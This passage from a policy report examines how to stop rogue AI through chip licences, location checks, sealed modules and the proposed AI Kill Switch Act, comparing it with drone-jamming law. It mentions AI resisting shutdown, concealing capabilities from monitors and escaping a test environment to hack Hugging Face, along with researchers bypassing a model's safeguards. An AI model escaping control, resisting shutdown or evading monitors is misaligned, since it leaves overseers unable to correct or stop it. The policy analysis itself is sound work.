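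3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The result is a licence that works only for that request.
4. The block checks the signature, using a public key built permanently into its circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Each calculation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its operation until another licence arrives.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. He estimates that 10,000 of the circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an NVIDIA H100.

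The design would also make a power cut more effective. In an ordinary data centre, a rogue agent might resume when the electricity came back, but Petrie's chips would restart with no allowance and stay locked until somebody licensed them again.

Petrie mentions national regulators or the countries in an international agreement as possible authorisers, but does not settle on one. He recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can issue a licence. If the chips lose contact with the authoriser, they keep working until their allowance runs out. He suggests licences that last for days, so people have time to restore the connection or deliver a new licence by satellite or on a storage device.

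Long licences also delay a deliberate shutdown. If a chip has enough allowance left for three days at full speed when the authoriser stops renewing its licence, it could run for those three days, or for a month at a tenth of the speed. A rogue AI would have about as much time after a grid cut if its data centre had three days of generator fuel.

No working prototype of such an off-switch seems to exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and puts off-switches among those that still need research. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

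A simpler version might come sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that companies may be able to add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware switch as the fastest option, but he considers it less secure. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, so licensing parts of a chip is commercially practical, although Intel's product does not have to withstand a government or a rogue AI.

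### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location can be checked by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between sending the message and receiving the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply proves less, because a busy network also causes delays.

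*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a message to an AI chip, and the chip uses its secret key to prove its identity when it replies. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. NVIDIA is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of the same principle on rented cloud chips. The test combined timings from many places and rejected any claimed location that was too far from one of those places. Of the 169 probes that responded, one gave a physically impossible result because its own registered location was wrong, and the method discarded that reading.

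In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the chipmaker would install the keys and run the servers. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The checks work only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so they would not reveal the theft of chips from a warehouse.

A chip that fails to reply would keep running unless its maker added "region locking", which Ansari describes as disabling a chip whose location nobody can verify. Avellar and Grunewald intend the checks to detect violations, and they suggest a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

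Supporters want location checks mainly to prevent chip smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends them as a way to keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. After a loss of control, the checks could also help responders find the chips an AI is using, if they already know which chips those are. But a location check doesn't show what a chip is running, so responders could not use it to pick out the rogue system among thousands of ordinary ones.

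### Sealed modules that enforce rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor to supervise it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could confirm facts about the chip's work without revealing the user's data. It could also enforce rules, such as the licences and the limits on the number of calculations and the size of training datasets mentioned in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

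If someone tampered with the enclosure, the module would erase its secret keys. Designers could also have the module blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip. That would be damage, whereas an expired licence causes something like an upset, which a new licence can clear.

Ansari describes a proposal for licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. Without that approval, the licence would expire and the chip would stop or slow down. The module could check some rules, such as a fixed limit on calculations, without an outside signal.

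The designers are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Ansari adds that all the chip's data would have to pass through the guarantee processor, and that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

| | Who would hold the keys | If the signal is lost | Maturity |
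|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | A regulator or several countries | Works until the allowance runs out, then stops or slows | Detailed design for new chips; firmware version may be possible sooner |
| Location check | The chipmaker, with a separate key in each chip | Keeps running, but may prompt an inspection | Prototype on the H100; NVIDIA is developing a product |
| FlexHEG | Possibly a group of governments | Depends on the rules installed | Concept |

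A complete stop may be more than responders need. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete stop too drastic because it would also disrupt other programs on the same system. It instead proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed but that hardware can slow by degrees.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA says good security uses several layers of protection so that one failure can't bring down the whole system, while a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that the owner cannot remove and attackers could exploit. It points out that hospitals, air traffic radar and city traffic systems use its chips, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's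 parking brake.

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to read what the chip encrypted. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and NVIDIA says the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined people's confidence in it.

NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to say this, though that does not make its technical argument wrong. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

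Some of this criticism applies poorly to the published designs, however. NVIDIA objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but buyers would know about a licence required by law, even if they did not consent to it. A licence also only allows or prevents calculations, whereas the Clipper Chip gave the government access to private messages. Petrie requires that his security blocks neither leak data nor alter results. The FlexHEG designers recommend open-source components so that outsiders can inspect them, and Petrie wants auditors to take apart a sample of finished chips.

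These safeguards address only part of NVIDIA's objection. Thousands of security blocks make it harder to use a chip without permission, but NVIDIA also worries about someone stopping chips that should be running. Extra blocks don't help with that, because they all depend on the same authoriser. If every copy of the authoriser's keys were lost, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

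Sharing the keys among several holders protects against one who is careless or dishonest, but requiring all of them to approve each renewal makes failures more likely. Suppose five holders are each available 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About one renewal in 20 would fail if all five had to approve it, compared with about one in 100,000 if any three were enough, and a thief would still need three keys. A majority rule is better on these invented figures, though one network failure could cut off several holders at once.

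The political difficulty may be greater. Ansari considers it the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to let one authority switch off their computers. A majority vote would spread that power, but a country might still be outvoted.

One forum contributor suggested making chips easier to damage with an electromagnetic pulse, but anyone able to produce a pulse could exploit that weakness because it would require no key.

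### When a hospital's licence isn't renewed

Suppose a hospital runs AI software on its own server to look for signs of stroke in brain scans. A flood cuts the server's connection to the authoriser when its chips have three days of allowance left, and repairs take five days. A rogue agent is running on another server of the same kind, also with three days left, and the authoriser has deliberately stopped renewing that server's licence. Neither server receives a renewal, and the chips cannot detect whether the cause is a broken connection or a deliberate refusal.

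| What the chips do without renewal | Hospital | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after three days | No scan software for two days | Stops after three days |
| Carry on as normal | No interruption | Never stops |
| Slow to 1 per cent of full speed after three days | A 30-second analysis takes 50 minutes | An hour's work takes 100 hours |
| Stop after 14 days, with a longer licence | No interruption | Runs for 14 days |

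The 1 per cent figure comes from a RAND licensing proposal that Ansari describes. Fifty minutes may be acceptable for a routine scan but not for a suspected stroke.

If chips kept running without a valid licence, the licence would give no control over a rogue agent, so a scheme meant to stop rogue systems has to accept some accidental shutdowns. The harm these do in a hospital, for example, depends on what it can fall back on. Doctors can read scans without the software, though more slowly, and the hospital could arrange to receive licences on a storage device. A machine that adjusted a patient's treatment by itself would need a safer fallback than stopping.

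The flood might also interrupt the server's power. In Petrie's design, losing power would reset the allowance to zero, and the software would stay off until a new licence arrived, even if the old one had two weeks left. Such a hospital would need reliable backup power for the server as well as a second way to renew its licence.

Giving hospitals long licences and large training sites short ones would make sense, but the authorities could not quickly stop any server with a long licence. A rogue AI might not need a large site, because a strong open-weight model can run on a single server.

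### What the US Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act aims to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China and other restricted countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would increase government spending by about $12 million through 2031. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

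*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed for the defence bill in June, does not require a shutdown mechanism. Under one clause, nothing in the measure directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a "geofencing" mechanism, which limits where a chip works. The clause doesn't ban either one. The measure also does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks.

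Even electronic location checks are optional in that text, since the department could instead accept regular audits, or statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. A stricter August 2025 version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification".

If the final law keeps the June wording, the department will have a year to introduce the requirement, which will apply to chips exported to or transferred within other countries. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a year is too long and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. Rehman has no legal training, but the second point is a fair reading of the text, and an inspection is less useful if the owner knows when to expect it.

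The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 its US trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's work on location checks makes his account plausible.

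Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. This requirement would be much closer to Petrie's proposal, and to what someone would need to stop a rogue AI.

### Chips that would not have the mechanism

A new mechanism would not cover most existing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep working for years with limited guarantees or none, even if their makers could add some functions later. A single server of those chips could keep a rogue AI running.

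Other manufacturers might not cooperate. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives governments some control, but Ansari warns that this advantage may fade before the mechanisms are ready. Buyers who dislike a built-in switch might also choose a supplier without one. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows for this competition by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US companies.

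That text also excludes chips already in the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The second exclusion protects makers of games consoles and medical scanners from rules meant for AI companies, but it also exempts the consumer graphics chips that volunteers have already used to train a model over the internet. This exemption leaves a serious gap in any plan to stop smaller models that people have already downloaded.

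## Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds

A shutdown also needs someone with the legal right to order it. US law now sets out which officers may jam a drone, how they must train and whom they must tell. It has no comparable rules for AI. In June 2026 the federal government used its powers over exports to make an AI company withdraw two models. In July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order such a shutdown directly.

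### Why a stadium owner cannot jam a drone

Since 1990, Section 333 of the Communications Act has made it illegal to "willfully or maliciously interfere with or cause interference to any radio communications" that the government has authorised. The ban applies to individuals, companies, and state and local governments, according to *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026), a ruling by the FCC, the US radio regulator. A stadium owner therefore may not jam a drone hovering over the crowd, even if it looks dangerous. The federal government is exempt because courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include it unless Congress indicates otherwise.

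Other ways of stopping a drone may break other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) notes that intercepting a drone's signals may violate wiretapping law and that taking over its controls may violate anti-hacking law. Shooting the drone down may count as destroying an aircraft.

In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from several of these laws so they could protect particular sites. Until late 2025, only federal bodies such as those departments and the Department of Defense could legally disable a drone, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025).

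### What local police must do before jamming

The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended these powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison staff. It also let the two federal departments act whenever necessary to enforce the law or protect the public, and not only to defend listed sites. Federal rules issued in July 2026 explain how a local police force can use the new power at, for example, a football match:

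1. An officer completes a two-week residential course at an FBI training centre in Alabama. An online course is enough for officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots.
2. The police force adopts a written policy and chooses equipment of a type that federal agencies have approved.
3. A senior official signs a plan for the match, and the force notifies the FBI centre in advance. A prison or power station can have a standing plan for up to 365 days.
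4. The officer decides, from all the circumstances, whether a drone poses a credible threat. Any response must be proportionate.
5. The force tells the FAA within five minutes of activating the equipment.
6. It reports the results, including any unintended consequences, within 48 hours.

The five-minute rule addresses one of the failures in Texas, where border staff fired a laser without coordinating with the FAA. But the rule applies to state and local agencies, and the border staff were federal.

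Few police forces can use the power yet. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. The centre gave priority to cities hosting World Cup matches.

The legal basis for jamming is also in dispute. The SAFER SKIES Act lists the laws that trained officers may disregard, and Section 333 is not on the list. The FCC acknowledges this but reasons that officers working under federal supervision share the federal government's exemption. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the agency in August to reconsider. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that the FCC cannot create an exemption that Congress left out, and that local police act for themselves rather than as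 federal agents. CTIA has a good point about the wording, but the SAFER SKIES Act also expressly allows officers to interfere with the radio signals that control a drone, and that permission would mean little if Section 333 still prohibited it.

CTIA is also worried about interference. The FCC has given qualifying agencies permission to transmit anywhere in the country for 180 days, until about 29 December 2026 if counted from the day of the order. CTIA wants the FCC to start with a monitored pilot and to make police notify or consult the affected radio users first. It also wants the "stop buzzer" rule for experimental transmitters to apply, so that a phone company losing calls could contact someone able to switch off the jammer.

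Britain also bans deliberate radio interference, but its police rely on a more general exception. Under the Police Act 1997, a senior officer can authorise interference with radio signals if it is necessary to prevent or detect serious crime and is proportionate. Judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, oversee these authorisations and can cancel them. The British system puts more emphasis on independent review than the American one, which focuses more on training and approved equipment.

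### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

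According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. The episode supports his argument, because an order about foreigners, issued under a law Congress wrote to control exports, also cut off Americans.

The order also shows that a government can take a commercial model offline worldwide without cutting anyone's electricity. Colgan and colleagues found that US officials could not lawfully cut electricity fast enough. The order worked because Anthropic served the models itself and complied.

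### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill's text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices.
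- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The $100 million covers computing alone, not salaries or data. The bill does not set a date for measuring the price, so a model might drop below the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year and could correct this.

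Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. When writing the detailed rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

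- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this loss of control and gives examples, such as an AI gaining access to its own weights without permission.

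Only the second requires harm. An agent that ignored a minor restriction to finish its task might count as a loss of control. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so in such a case the bill might allow only the suspension of one account, but the decision would depend heavily on the Secretary's judgement.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model weights and records of the system's activity, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. Preserving the weights keeps evidence and makes the shutdown reversible, but the bill sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for lifting one when the danger has passed.

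A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order and up to $2 million for other violations. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times that. A company earning $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day and could afford to pay the larger fine for a while. DHS could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against such a company.

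### The testing exemption

The four incidents do not count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people look for a system's flaws. Without this exemption, a company could face a shutdown order for testing its model thoroughly and finding bad behaviour.

But one of the incidents that prompted the bill began in a test. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. The bill says that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the testing exemption ended when the models escaped. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The bill also may not cover one of the models, which was unreleased, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. Adding a sentence that ends the exemption once an AI leaves its test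 environment would settle the first question but not the second.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses both the OpenAI incident and the one that led to the export order. It calls that order an awkward use of the law. The bill's emergency power might not have applied to either incident. Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Anthropic's safeguards, but the bill's list of incidents does not include that discovery.

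### Status in December 2026

The bill, H.R. 9917, had 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and the House had not held a recorded vote on it, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Congress had not passed it by early December. In August, Lieu had said it needed to pass in 2026, citing unauthorised hacks by AI models (Ted Lieu's office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

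Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. The poll result does not show how many would also let DHS order a shutdown.

### Three objections from Lawfare

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The sponsors say their bill gives the government what Lieu calls "clear authority and process". The bill answers some of these questions better than others.

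The bill clearly gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the director of CISA after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. It is less clear that the order would reach someone able to carry it out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that the organisation with technical control of a shutdown mechanism may not be the AI's developer or owner. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little from AI for the bill to cover it. The developer might be large enough but has no way to turn off the agent, and the company that houses the machines could unplug them but would not normally meet the bill's definition. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide and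 neglecting how to carry out the decision.

The sponsors can point out that an order could shut off anything from one account to the whole system. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, whether that means blocking one network address or disconnecting a data centre. The bill's standard is slightly different. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the clause does not mention the harm that the shutdown itself might do. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not require the Secretary to consider it again before issuing an order. That omission could be serious if hospitals depended on the model.

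The bill may be too restrictive about when the government can act. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred". This requirement protects companies from orders based on speculation, and the low thresholds for concealment and loss of control mean that DHS would not have to wait for deaths. But a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and an AI system able to copy itself elsewhere in hours could do so before DHS learned of the incident.

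### Whether a required switch would create new dangers

Other critics object to requiring kill switches at all. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) dismisses the idea as science fiction that makes for bad policy. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, argues that required kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure.

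The AI Kill Switch Act is a poor match for the Clipper Chip, the encryption chip with a government backdoor that NVIDIA also cited. The Act would give DHS no key or remote control, and the company would carry out the shutdown itself. A developer that serves its own model can already do most of what the bill requires. The concern about infrastructure is stronger, and it resembles NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure. A mistaken order, or an intruder who gained control of a company's shutdown system, could interrupt every service that relied on that company's model.

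Supporters argue that being able to stop AI models would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. The comparison fits a company's ability to stop its own model, but a driver decides when to brake, while under this bill the government could also decide when to stop a model.

### Other governments

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, but the order does not itself create a power to shut down AI systems. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. The AI safety law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to report serious incidents but does not let the state order a shutdown.

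British proposals would target buildings as well as companies. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the proposal and published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. According to Computer Weekly, the amendment is meant to deal with AI that poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

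Unlike the US bill, this power could cover a licensed model in a rented building, whatever the revenue of the firm running the model. The minister would still have to know which building to close, and the power would not cover a private server outside a data centre.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government had rejected the calls for a kill switch by 14 September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). In February, members of Parliament had proposed adding AI risks to the bill's incident-reporting rules, but a minister objected that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not single out one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). That argument is weaker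 against an emergency power, because stopping a program that can copy itself may require different measures from repairing a failed system.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These enforcement powers were due to apply from August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which suits a compliance dispute better than an emergency lasting a few hours.

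China has broader powers that do not depend on a definition of rogue AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations or commits serious ones. Its Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Such a restriction could quickly cut off an AI's connections, but it would also disrupt communications for everyone else in the area.

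An order from any of these governments works only if someone can carry it out. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means "a declaration rather than a control".

### The drone and AI rules compared

| | Local police jamming a drone (SAFER SKIES Act) | Federal shutdown order (AI Kill Switch Act, not yet law) |
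|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible threat to people or a protected site | One of the listed incidents has already occurred |
| Decision-maker | A certified officer, following a plan signed by a senior official | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two others |
| Speed | Can be immediate once a trained crew is in place | No deadline for the decision; the company has 15 days to report an incident |
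| Review | A report within 48 hours, then reports twice a year | A request to reconsider within 48 hours or a court petition within 60 days; no automatic pause |
| Liability for mistakes | Relief from several criminal laws and, if the FCC's ruling stands, from the jamming ban | No compensation for the company or its customers |

The drone rules let a junior official act on a threat because a drone may arrive within a minute and a mistake usually affects one aircraft. A mistaken AI shutdown could affect millions of users, which justifies a more senior decision-maker. This makes the decision slower, and the AI bill does not make up for the delay with better preparation. A police officer needs two weeks of training before jamming a drone, but the bill does not require DHS or the company to rehearse a shutdown. The bill's standards for how to shut down a model would be voluntary, and DHS would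 check the company's work only after an order.

Police must notify the FBI centre before an operation and contact the FAA within minutes of switching on the equipment. An AI company, by contrast, would warn its users after receiving a shutdown order, as far as practicable. A hospital or utility would be better prepared if it had agreed beforehand on what to do when the model stopped, but the bill does not require such plans.

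Liability could affect how soon anyone acts. Someone hurt by a falling drone would probably have to bring an ordinary claim against the police force, and a business that lost its AI service might sue the provider. The bill does not protect the provider from such lawsuits, even if it shuts down a model before the government orders it to. A provider that expected its customers to sue would therefore have a reason to wait for the order.
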